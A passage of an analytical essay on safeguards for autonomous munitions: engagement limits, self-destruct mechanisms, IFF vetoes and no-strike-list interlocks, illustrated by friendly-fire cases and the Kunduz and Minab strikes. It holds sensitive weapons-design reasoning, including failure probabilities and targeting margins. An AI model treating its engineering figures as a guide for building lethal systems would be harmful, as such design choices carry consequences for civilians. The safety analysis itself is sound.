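The directive sets no maximum area or duration. A commander who intends a munition to search a hundred square kilometres for six hours can satisfy the clause, however many civilian trucks are in the area. An assessor who wants a numerical bound must derive one, for instance by setting a tolerable number of wrong nominations and working backwards through the formula above.

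The clause may also change in the update the White House ordered in June 2026. In a letter to the defence secretary that month, Senator Gallego (2026) listed geographic limits among the things the directive ensures. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a revision that sped up fielding or shortened testing.

### What the munition does at the limit

A munition that reaches a limit can stop being a threat in several ways, which people often confuse. The main international definitions are in Amended Protocol II, the 1996 rules on mines and booby traps under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The table applies these definitions to the example munition and also includes the abort.

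| Action | What the munition does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | Gives up the attack, then circles, flies home or comes down | A munition that may still be able to explode |
| Self-destruct | Destroys itself automatically, usually by exploding | Fragments, and damage to whatever was nearby |
| Self-neutralise | Uses a built-in mechanism to make itself inoperable | Intact explosive that the munition can no longer set off |
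| Self-deactivate | Becomes inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good | Intact explosive, possibly live until the part runs out |

The protocol also sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

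If self-destruction performs no better than the protocol demands, the back-up has to deactivate 99 of every 100 leftover mines. This is easier than it sounds. Although a shared cause of failure usually makes a pair of protections less reliable, a battery that dies early stops an electronic self-destruct mechanism but also deactivates the mine.

Deadlines of 30 and 120 days would be far too long for a munition that flies for half an hour. A munition that self-destructs over a village street could kill the people the limit was supposed to protect, while one that only neutralises itself leaves explosive there for a child or a scrap dealer to pick up. A sensibly designed munition would abort, fly to a place the commander had chosen in advance and self-destruct there, with neutralisation and a draining battery as backups.

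Self-destruction is also a detonation, so it creates another firing path. If every abort triggers self-destruction, learned software that is allowed to call for an abort can set off the warhead wherever the munition is. Only instruments such as the clock and the position receiver should trigger self-destruction, and the fuze must block self-destruction until the munition is well clear of its crew.

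### What sensor-fuzed weapons show about limits

Sensor-fuzed weapons have combined limits of area, time and target type for decades. A shell or bomb releases submunitions that descend over an area, scan the ground for something that resembles a vehicle, and fire at it. Each submunition can search only until it lands, and it scans a patch of ground at most a few hundred metres across. Neither limit depends on a clock or a satellite receiver, although the crew can still fire the shell at the wrong patch.

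The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most cluster munitions but exempts some sensor-fuzed ones. To qualify, a munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and designed to "detect and engage a single target object". Each must also have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The treaty sets no maximum failure rate for either device.

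The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS are artillery shells that carry two submunitions each, and the states that use them treat both as exempt from the treaty's ban. The exemption covers only weapons with fewer than ten submunitions. The American CBU-105 bomb carries ten canisters with four warheads each, so it is over the limit whether one counts canisters or warheads. The treaty therefore bans it for member states, which do not include the United States.

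Textron, which made the CBU-105, claimed that more than 99% of the warheads worked or made themselves safe. American export rules allowed at most 1% to remain unexploded. When Human Rights Watch investigated attacks by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen from 2015, it found that some warheads had never left their canisters and others had separated without exploding. These findings don't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the warheads that worked. They do suggest that failures come in groups. One canister that fails to release its four warheads leaves 10% of the bomb's load on the ground. If such failures are common in combat but rare on a test range, a 99% success rate from the range would overstate the weapon's reliability in combat. There seems to be no independent public count for SMArt or BONUS, although Ukraine has used both.

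Dud rates also measure only one kind of failure. A submunition that detects and destroys a bus does not count as a failure by this measure. It would also meet the treaty's criterion on targets, because a bus is a single target object.

### Why a limit on target type is weaker

A limit on target type meets the same obstacle as a runtime monitor, because no instrument measures whether a truck is military. If the commander allows attacks only on military trucks, the recogniser has to apply that limit, and a wrong nomination is by definition a case in which it has called a civilian truck military. In the notation used for independent failures,

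P(type limit permits the attack, given a wrong nomination) = 1.

Adding this limit to a recogniser that already nominates only military trucks therefore has no effect on wrong attacks.

Narrowing the target type can still reduce errors. A recogniser is less likely to mistake a civilian truck for a tank than for a military truck, so a munition that may attack only tanks would probably make fewer errors. Testers would have to measure how many fewer in places like those where the munition will fly.

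The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues for narrow target types for a different reason, which is that an object's status as a target can change. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships, which are almost always legitimate targets. A civilian vehicle can become a legitimate target through its use and then stop being one. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. A perfect recogniser would not solve this, because the bus looks the same throughout. A short time limit would help, because it leaves less time for the bus's use to change.

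The organisation had already taken a similar position in May 2021, when it called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and for limits on the target types, duration, geographical scope and scale of the rest. It also suggested using these only where no civilians are present. That would prevent the error with civilian trucks, but only if somebody knows that no civilians are in the area or will enter it.

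Some target types have features that ordinary instruments can measure. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, homes in on radar signals. A fixed program can compare a signal's frequency and pulse pattern with a list, so an inspectable rule can restrict this weapon to certain kinds of transmitter. However, civilian and military radars sometimes use similar frequencies, and the signal carries no information about whether civilians live near the antenna.

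Speed is a useful limit on target type in air defence, and radar can measure it directly, without machine learning. Airliners cruise at roughly 250 metres per second, so a rule that forbids firing at anything slower than 600 metres per second would protect every airliner in service. The rule would also stop the battery from firing at most cruise missiles and drones, which are slower than that. Speed hardly helps to separate military trucks from civilian ones, because both drive at the same speeds.

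A limit on size could stop the example munition from attacking cars, but many civilian trucks are as long as military ones, and a city bus is longer than most tanks. The measurement may also depend on learned software to separate the vehicle from its shadow. If it does, the assessor has to treat the measurement as part of the recogniser.

In all these cases, the measured feature can rule objects out but cannot show that the remaining objects are lawful targets. An assessor can accept it as an extra condition on an attack and give it credit for the objects it excludes. In the example, a minimum length that every civilian truck exceeds would exclude none of them, so the expected number of wrong nominations would stay at 0.6.

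Britain's Brimstone missile can fly past friendly troops without searching, look for armoured vehicles with its radar inside a set area, and destroy itself if it finds none. It applies the area limit using measurements from its navigation system, but it must interpret radar echoes to choose a vehicle. For operations in Afghanistan, Britain added a laser seeker so that aircrew could mark the individual target, because the rules of engagement there made it hard to leave the choice of target to the missile.

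The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles and ships, but only if they select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. This target type is broad. An incoming rocket is an easy case because radar can track its speed and path, but a truck approaching a gate also counts as materiel, even though somebody is driving it.

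### What the Geneva talks have settled

Governments have been discussing international limits in Geneva for more than a decade. CCW members agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later took over the work.

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), in its draft of 18 December 2025, came close to listing engagement limits. Under the draft, States should restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements", and keep each weapon within a defined perimeter. A weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. An assessor can turn that last requirement into a firm design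 rule that no learned component may write to the memory holding the limits.

The limit on the number of engagements matters most when commanders launch weapons in groups. If fifty munitions each search a different square kilometre with three civilian trucks, the expected number of wrong nominations is only 0.06 per munition but three for the group. A fixed counter can enforce a cap on attacks, but the cap has to cover the whole operation because a munition that dives on its target can attack only once.

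Other parts of the December draft were looser. It called for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that have self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanisms. A munition with an off switch and no automatic mechanism would qualify, even though nobody could switch it off once the radio link failed. The draft also restricted these weapons to "military objects", a vaguer phrase than the ICRC's. By July 2026 the draft report no longer included this limit on target types, and in August the ICRC asked governments to restore its preferred wording.

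The convention's 128 member states agreed on a final set of elements on 4 September, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been dropped, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Anyone assessing a weapon should therefore check the adopted report rather than the December draft.

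Before the adoption, the group's chair recorded an understanding, preserved in another automatic transcript from the United Nations, that distinguishes a specific group of targets that military personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the weapon chooses. A weapon restricted to a category still counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system. On this reading, "military trucks in the valley" is a category, while "the convoy we photographed this morning" is a specific group. The distinction is useful for sorting limits on target type by how much people have chosen, but it doesn't guarantee that the weapon will find the right convoy. If the convoy has moved since morning, the recogniser has to pick it out of the traffic.

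The convention's review conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument instead of turning the elements into a treaty. The group must also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so one determined opponent can block a new measure.

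Even a treaty might not set the numerical limits missing from the Pentagon's directive. The December draft set no maximum area, duration or number of engagements, and it left commanders to choose limits that would let them anticipate and control the weapon's effects. To choose those limits for the example munition, somebody still has to estimate how many civilian trucks will be on the road.

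## Adding a veto for friendly forces

Limits on area, time and target type give little protection to the munition's own side. An accurate recogniser is more dangerous to friendly troops than to civilians. The recogniser in the running example nominates 2% of civilian trucks but 90% of military trucks, including friendly ones. To protect friendly forces, designers can add a veto, an interlock that can forbid an attack but cannot order one. For aircraft, the usual veto is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

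### Challenge and reply

An interrogator on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft sends the challenge. A transponder in the friendly aircraft receives it and returns a code. The interrogator checks the code, then uses the reply's direction and delay to match it to an object on the radar. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply from an aircraft 30 kilometres away should arrive about 200 microseconds after the challenge is sent, plus a fixed time for the transponder to respond.

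A fixed rule can compare the codes and block firing if they match, without any machine learning, and an engineer can inspect the whole rule. A hard veto is one the operator cannot override.

IFF has several modes, which can work alone or in parallel. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes two that mattered in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mode 1 was an unencrypted code that all Coalition aircraft used, and Mode 4 was encrypted. American and allied forces have since moved to Mode 5, which is also encrypted. Military aircraft can also answer civilian air traffic controllers in an unencrypted mode that airliners use.

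### Why silence is weak evidence

Suppose a friendly aircraft gives a valid reply 95% of the time, and an enemy aircraft fakes one 0.1% of the time. A valid reply is then 950 times as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy, while silence is about 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend.

The probability that a silent aircraft is an enemy depends partly on the ratio of friendly to enemy aircraft. If 100 friendly aircraft are flying for every enemy, there will be on average five silent friendly aircraft for every silent enemy, so about five in six silent aircraft are friendly. At the same ratio, only about one valid reply in 95,000 comes from an enemy.

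The calculation leaves out airliners, which never reply in that mode because they carry no encrypted military transponder. A friend may also fail to reply because its transponder is broken or its crew loaded the wrong codes, and a faulty interrogator makes everyone seem silent. A valid reply should therefore block an attack, but silence should only leave the veto unused. It should not raise the recogniser's confidence or satisfy the last condition for firing.

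### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began to descend, its flight path met the criteria that an American Patriot battery's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and they included the lack of an IFF reply.

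The Patriot crew's missile killed both men in the Tornado. The crew's screen had shown the aircraft as a missile coming straight at them, and they got no response when they challenged it by IFF. They had about one minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about. The most likely cause was a power failure, which might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during its mission. The battery had a working Mode 4 interrogator but no Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain.

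A hard veto would not have saved the Tornado, because the battery received no valid reply to trigger it. The veto itself had failed, and the same silence had helped the computer to classify the aircraft as a missile. According to the Ministry of Defence, a Mode 4 reply would have prevented that classification. For any friendly aircraft in this position,

P(no valid Mode 4 reply | classified as an anti-radiation missile) = 1.

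Checking Mode 4 again after the classification therefore added no protection, although the crew could easily have taken the missing reply as a second, independent sign of danger. Checking Mode 1 might have helped, but not if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

Other fixed rules could have helped. The board wanted criteria based on the threat from Iraq, and it thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited for its flight path to change. The Tornado was also following the published speed and height procedures for returning to base. A rule that protected aircraft on that route would not have needed a transponder, though an enemy who learned the route could have used it too.

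The American and British inquiries emphasised different things. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the transponder failure for the misidentification and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense". The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the crew's training and the rules of engagement. The commander who reviewed its findings added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should work for every kind of IFF failure.

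Three days later, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar after the battery had targeted the jet (FlightGlobal, 2004). Nobody was hurt. An aircraft transponder could not have protected the radar, because a Patriot battery sends identification challenges but does not answer them.

On 2 April, after the change from standby to ready status, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Two batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary of the investigation did not explain the mistake, so we can't tell whether a hard veto would have worked. A veto could have saved the jet only if the jet sent a valid reply and the batteries could read it.

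The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that identification systems had performed poorly and that the Army could not combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. It also thought Patriot had too much autonomy, as SpaceNews reported from a summary of the classified study. The problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the panel, which was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. By December 2004, the U.S. Army (2004) said it had improved Patriot by changing its hardware, software and tactics.

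The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18% of Patriot engagements in the invasion hit friendly aircraft. With two such incidents, that implies about eleven engagements, too few for a precise rate. Even if the engagements were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. The figure also excludes friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked but did not attack, in some cases probably because IFF worked.

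### USS Gettysburg and its own faulty IFF

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed within one or two aircraft lengths of the other jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing missiles and drones at the ships for hours, and Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

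This time the ship's half of the system failed. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian air force officer's analysis of the redacted investigation, reports that the ship's logbook recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the shootdown. The equipment failed and had to be reset five times in the last five hours, and the crew did not report this to the strike group. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators as saying that displays showed stale IFF data or no Mode 5 data.

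The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had just taken over and did not know about the malfunction. The ship's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and someone had tagged both jets as "unknown", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). But the first jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers.

A hard veto based on the ship's own IFF would not reliably have saved the jets, because the equipment that should have supplied the valid reply was failing. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog post that reconstructs the incident, reports that during such an attack ships had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly", and that Mode 5 was the last check before firing. If that is right, the lack of a valid reply left the veto unused and also gave the crew a reason to fire.

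An interlock that blocked firing whenever the ship's IFF was faulty might have saved the jets. A simple program could test the IFF by challenging a friendly aircraft whose position the crew already knew, such as the helicopter that was approaching Gettysburg's deck when the first missile launched. If the helicopter's transponder was on and the ship displayed no reply, the crew would have known that the lack of a reply from the jets was little evidence that they were hostile.

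But the ships were under real attack, and if each of the eleven daily faults lasted ten minutes, this interlock would have disabled Gettysburg's missiles for nearly two hours a day. A less drastic rule would let the crew keep firing during a fault, but only after checking another source, such as the carrier's list of aircraft still in the air. A ship facing a fast missile may have only seconds to make that check.

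The other source must also be independent. Link 16, the data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. According to The War Zone, a Navy officer told reporters that the software problem affecting IFF was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. A second ship might have had the same fault. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' combat system.

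Human intervention came too late. Gettysburg fired the second missile about 40 seconds after the first, but the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to give the order to cease fire, according to Air Force Times.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigators blamed the commanding officer most heavily, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The short public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites poor integration, training and backup but doesn't mention IFF, so an assessor who relied on it would not learn that the veto was broken.

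### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait

According to US Central Command, quoted by Ryan in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on 1 March 2026 (American time), during Iranian air and missile attacks. All six crew members survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still described it as friendly fire. A Chinese summary of the CBS report by 熊 (2026), *在伊朗被击落的美军飞行员，被曝此前也在科威特遭友军误击*, adds that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the jets.

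Neither government appears to have published an investigation, and there is no public account of what the F-15Es' transponders did. The jets may have replied correctly and the Kuwaitis fired anyway, in which case a hard veto would have prevented the losses. Or the two forces may not have had matching codes, in which case the veto would have failed. Until more is known, this case is not good evidence for or against a hard veto.

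### What the losses say about learned software

Patriot and Aegis run on programmed rules, so these cases don't show how often a learned component would err. A neural network might have recognised the Tornado, or it might have mistaken more aircraft for missiles than Patriot did.

These cases do provide evidence about vetoes, because a dead power supply or a faulty display defeats IFF whatever software proposes the target. They also show that inspectable rules can be wrong. Patriot's classification criteria were too broad, even though anyone with access to them could have read them.

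In Patriot, engineers could see that the lack of an IFF reply counted towards classifying an aircraft as a missile. A network trained on records that include IFF replies may also learn to treat silence as a sign of an enemy, but this would be harder to find because no written rule shows how much weight the network gives it. Designers can avoid this by sending IFF data only to the veto, not to the recogniser. An assessor can check the separation by tracing the data, without having to understand the network.

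### Faked replies and revealing signals

An enemy might try to fake a reply, but guessing is unlikely to work repeatedly if the codes are encrypted and keep changing. With 16 equally likely replies, for instance, a single guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right, and the chance of five correct guesses in a row is about one in a million.

In a cleverer attack, an enemy aircraft could relay the challenge to a friendly aircraft and send back its genuine answer. If the two aircraft are 30 kilometres apart, the signal travels an extra 60 kilometres and arrives 200 microseconds late. The interrogator can reject the reply because it appears to come from 30 kilometres beyond the object on the radar. This check works less well if the two aircraft are close together.

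A captured transponder with valid codes is harder to detect. Codes that expire quickly limit how long an enemy can use it, but they also prevent a friendly unit from identifying itself if its crew has not loaded the new ones.

In all these cases, a successful fake can only stop an attack. That may be disastrous for a ship if it holds fire on a real missile, but a loitering munition would only lose a target. An enemy who jams genuine replies can do more harm if the system treats a missing reply as permission to fire, because the defenders may shoot down their own aircraft. If IFF is only a veto, jamming removes its protection but does not make anyone a target.

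Transmitting can reveal a friendly aircraft's position, so its crew may switch the transponder off over enemy territory. An encrypted transponder that answers only valid challenges reduces this risk, because an enemy cannot easily trigger a reply. The challenge could also reveal the munition. Designers can limit that risk by having the munition send the challenge only after a target nomination, provided that the interlock prevents arming until the challenge has been sent and a working receiver has had time to detect a reply.

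### People and vehicles without transponders

Most ground troops carry no transponder. Even if a friendly truck had one that worked 95% of the time, the example munition would remain dangerous to it. Assuming that the operator approves every nomination and the failures are independent, the chance of an attack is

0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%.

That is more than twice the 2% risk to a civilian truck, even though no veto protects the truck. IFF cannot reduce the civilian risk. Airliners have civilian transponders, and a weapon could treat their replies as a veto, but those signals are unencrypted and easy to copy. Civilian trucks and people on foot have nothing comparable.

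One alternative for ground forces is to collect friendly positions and forbid attacks near them. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army was speeding up work on a system called Blue Force Tracking, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). A simple program can compare a munition's projected point of impact with a list of friendly positions, so this veto can be deterministic too.

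The veto's usefulness depends on how recent the positions are. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, so a position that old requires a protected circle of about 0.8 square kilometres. After five minutes the truck could be five kilometres away, and the circle grows to almost 79 square kilometres, nearly eight times the munition's search area. Soldiers on foot move more slowly, but if only their vehicle reports its position, the list will miss anyone who has walked away from the vehicle.

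## Adding a veto for protected places

Unlike a friendly truck, which may be kilometres from its last reported position, a hospital does not move, so a program needs only a stored boundary to protect it. Armed forces keep such places on a no-strike list, a register of sites that their own troops may not attack. Checking an aim point against the list is simple arithmetic, so it suits an interlock well, but keeping the list accurate is much harder.

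### How a site gets on the list and comes off it

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American procedure. Commands now use a classified revision, according to Defense Daily, so some of the rules may have changed.

The 2015 instruction sorts protected sites into two categories. The more sensitive one includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. The other includes private housing, markets, petrol stations and most power plants.

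Military units, intelligence agencies, allies and civilian departments can all nominate a site. Analysts supervised by the Defense Intelligence Agency check each nomination, and the combatant commander, who runs American operations in a region such as the Middle East, approves the list. A command may add an unverified site immediately if the site is at risk.

Each entry gives the site's name, country, identification number, category code and coordinates, and the method that produced the coordinates. Analysts should also record the corner points of the site's boundary. The instruction requires the same accuracy for a protected site as for a target, and warns that some satellite imagery is too coarse for automated tools.

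Staff must check every target against the latest list before an attack. Normally only the combatant commander or a designated representative can lift a site's protection, and the command must record when and why. The two exceptions are urgent strikes when intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the site for a military purpose, and cases where troops are under fire from the site.

The instruction calls for "frequent and routine reviews" of the list but doesn't specify how often. The only time limit it gives is for the images used in a damage estimate, which should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if a commander agrees and intelligence shows no changes. A footnote states that this rule does not set a standard for refreshing the database. Staff could therefore combine a photograph from last week with a ten-year-old record of a building's use. If they have no recent image, they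 must tell the commander about the extra risk, but the strike can still go ahead.

### Turning the check into an interlock

American planners draw a hazard area around the target. If a protected site lies inside it, they go through up to five levels of analysis, looking for a weapon, fuze setting or aim point that would spare the site. If they find none, they estimate the casualties, and a commander weighs these against the military advantage and may approve the strike. An interlock would instead block any strike whose hazard area overlapped a protected site.

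Let *d* be the distance from the aim point to the nearest edge of a protected boundary, *R* the radius within which the warhead is dangerous, and *E* an allowance for position error. The interlock refuses if

*d* ≤ *R* + *E*.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff combine two errors, the weapon's inaccuracy and the uncertainty in the target's position, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The stored boundary can be wrong too, so designers should add a third term. Suppose the example munition's warhead is dangerous within 60 metres. The munition lands within 12 metres of its aim point 90% of the time, and the same percentage applies to errors of 9 metres in the truck's position and 20 metres in the boundary. Then

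*E* = √(12² + 9² + 20²) = 25 metres,

and the interlock refuses any attack within 85 metres of the boundary. If a clinic's wall is 80 metres from the truck, the munition is blocked only because of the third term. Without it, the allowance would be 15 metres and the interlock would permit the attack.

An allowance that covers 90% of cases leaves one in ten with a larger error, though not always towards the clinic. If the errors follow a bell curve in each direction, covering 99% of cases requires √2 times that allowance, or about 35 metres.

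A moving truck needs a larger margin because the example munition is too low to abort in about the last two seconds of its dive. In that time, a truck at 15 metres per second could get about 35 metres closer to the clinic. Designers can enlarge every boundary before launch, so that the onboard program only has to check whether the projected point of impact falls inside one. The instruction allows planners to use a similar method for moving targets.

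With the 85-metre margin, a clinic 40 metres square closes off about 0.04 square kilometres, or 4% of a one-square-kilometre search area. Ten well-spaced clinics would close off nearly 40%. The second category includes people's homes, so a hard veto on it would close off almost all of any town. A hard veto is therefore practical only for the first category.

If a target doesn't overlap any entry on the list of protected places, that is only weak evidence that it is unprotected, much as an aircraft's failure to answer an identification request is weak evidence that it is hostile. The list may be missing entries, and an empty list would permit every attack. The interlock should therefore block arming unless it has a complete, current list and a reliable position.

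### Kunduz: nobody compared the coordinates

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, where the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) was treating patients. MSF counted 42 dead. It had given the military the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, presented the findings of the military's investigation that November.

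The list was first missing from the firing path at take-off, when the crew left in a hurry without the usual briefing or the no-strike information. An electronic failure in flight then cut off video and data messages. The crew were meant to strike a different building, which the Taliban had seized. After the aircraft moved away to avoid a suspected missile threat, its targeting system pointed them to an open field. They looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had, and chose the hospital.

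The second chance came about a minute before the gunship fired. The crew gave their headquarters the hospital's coordinates. The headquarters had access to the list, but nobody there noticed the match.

A program could have made that comparison in a fraction of a second. But it would have had to check the actual aim point, because the intended building was not a protected site and would have passed. A rule against firing without a list would also have stopped the gunship, though the crew could not then have supported troops on the ground until they got one.

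The estimation procedure would have been a poor place for the interlock, because the instruction the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued two months later does not require a formal damage estimate for aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, which includes the guns on an AC-130. Targets still need checking against the list, so the check has to be part of the firing path whether or not anyone prepares an estimate.

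According to Campbell, the headquarters also believed troops on the ground needed immediate protection. If the crew could have overridden a refusal with a button, that belief might have led them to press it. A refusal should at least display the name of the protected site, so nobody overrides it thinking the building is something else.

### Minab: the record itself was wrong

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard compound, on land that had once been part of the compound.

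The death toll is uncertain. Airwars (2026), which identified victims by name where it could, recorded at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Iranian officials contradicted one another, and IranWire quotes one who gave a total of 110 pupils but a breakdown into boys and girls that adds up to 120.

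The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and public knowledge of it comes from leaks. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials involved in the investigation.

The evidence that the data was outdated is fairly strong, because several news organisations reported it from their own sources. In March, two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data might explain the strike. According to The Jerusalem Post, the New York Times reported that Defense Intelligence Agency data had labelled the school a military target. Satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between the school and the base. According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

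No published finding appears to settle whether the school was on the no-strike list. It probably was not. Under the 2015 instruction, commands start a list by searching the main intelligence database for category codes such as the one for civilian schools. That search would miss a school whose only record carried a military code. The same database also informs the choice of targets, so one wrong record could put the school on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list:

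P(no-strike list omits the school | database labels it military) ≈ 1.

Commands must compare the two lists for conflicts, but in this case they would have found none. A hard veto using this no-strike list would not have blocked the strike.

Under the instruction's rule for sites like this school, staff should give a protected site on a military base its own record and assume it is still in civilian use unless someone confirms otherwise. They can apply the rule only if someone has noticed that the school is there.

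The role of AI is less clear. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale intelligence. Palantir, which makes the current version, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true. The site was already labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it entered Maven, and it later became a recommended target for the first day. Nothing public shows that Maven created the wrong label, but if the officials are right, some staff took the lack of a warning as evidence that the record was sound.

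Other claims have less support. Straight Arrow News reports that, according to CNN's sources, targeting databases carried warnings about out-of-date records and senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. American officials neither confirmed nor denied this. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. That is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission's report is not binding, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

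If CNN's sources are right, and the school's record carried one of those warnings, a different interlock could have prevented the strike: a fixed rule that refuses any target whose record is past its review date. The rule would only need to compare dates, but a new date shows just that somebody marked the record as reviewed. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff working that fast might have updated the dates without looking at the sites.

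### Which errors a hard veto prevents

The two attacks had different causes, and there are other ways for a protected site to come under attack.

| Error | Does a hard veto prevent the attack? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The site is missing from the list | No | Nominations from a source independent of the target files |
| The entry is stale, because a clinic has moved | No; the veto protects the old building | Regular checks against recent images and local reports |
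| The coordinates are wrong | Only if the error is within the allowance | A second, separate measurement |
| Nobody consults the list | Yes, if the program checks the actual aim point | A rule against arming without a current list |
| The weapon misses its aim point | Only for ordinary misses that the margin covers | Guidance tests, and an abort if the munition leaves its predicted path |

Kunduz belongs in the fourth row and Minab probably in the first. In the last row, a larger margin gives little protection against a broken fin or a failed guidance system, which could send the munition anywhere within its range. The instruction's damage estimates do not cover such malfunctions.

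According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target. A hard veto helps if the misidentified object is a listed building, as in Kunduz. It doesn't protect the civilian truck in the running example unless the truck is near a protected site.

### Letting learned software add entries but not remove them

A learned component could help find missing sites by comparing old and new satellite images for changes like those visible in Minab, such as a new wall or play markings on the ground. A person familiar with the work, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, said that after the strike Palantir added a tool to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and that it has already caught some anomalies. The tool has no public error rate.

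Suppose ten of 1,000 proposed targets have become schools or clinics, and the software flags 90% of those ten and 5% of the rest. It would flag about 58 targets, nine of them correctly. Blocking those 58 until a person has reviewed them would be a modest burden. The software would miss one protected site, so unflagged targets would still need the ordinary review.

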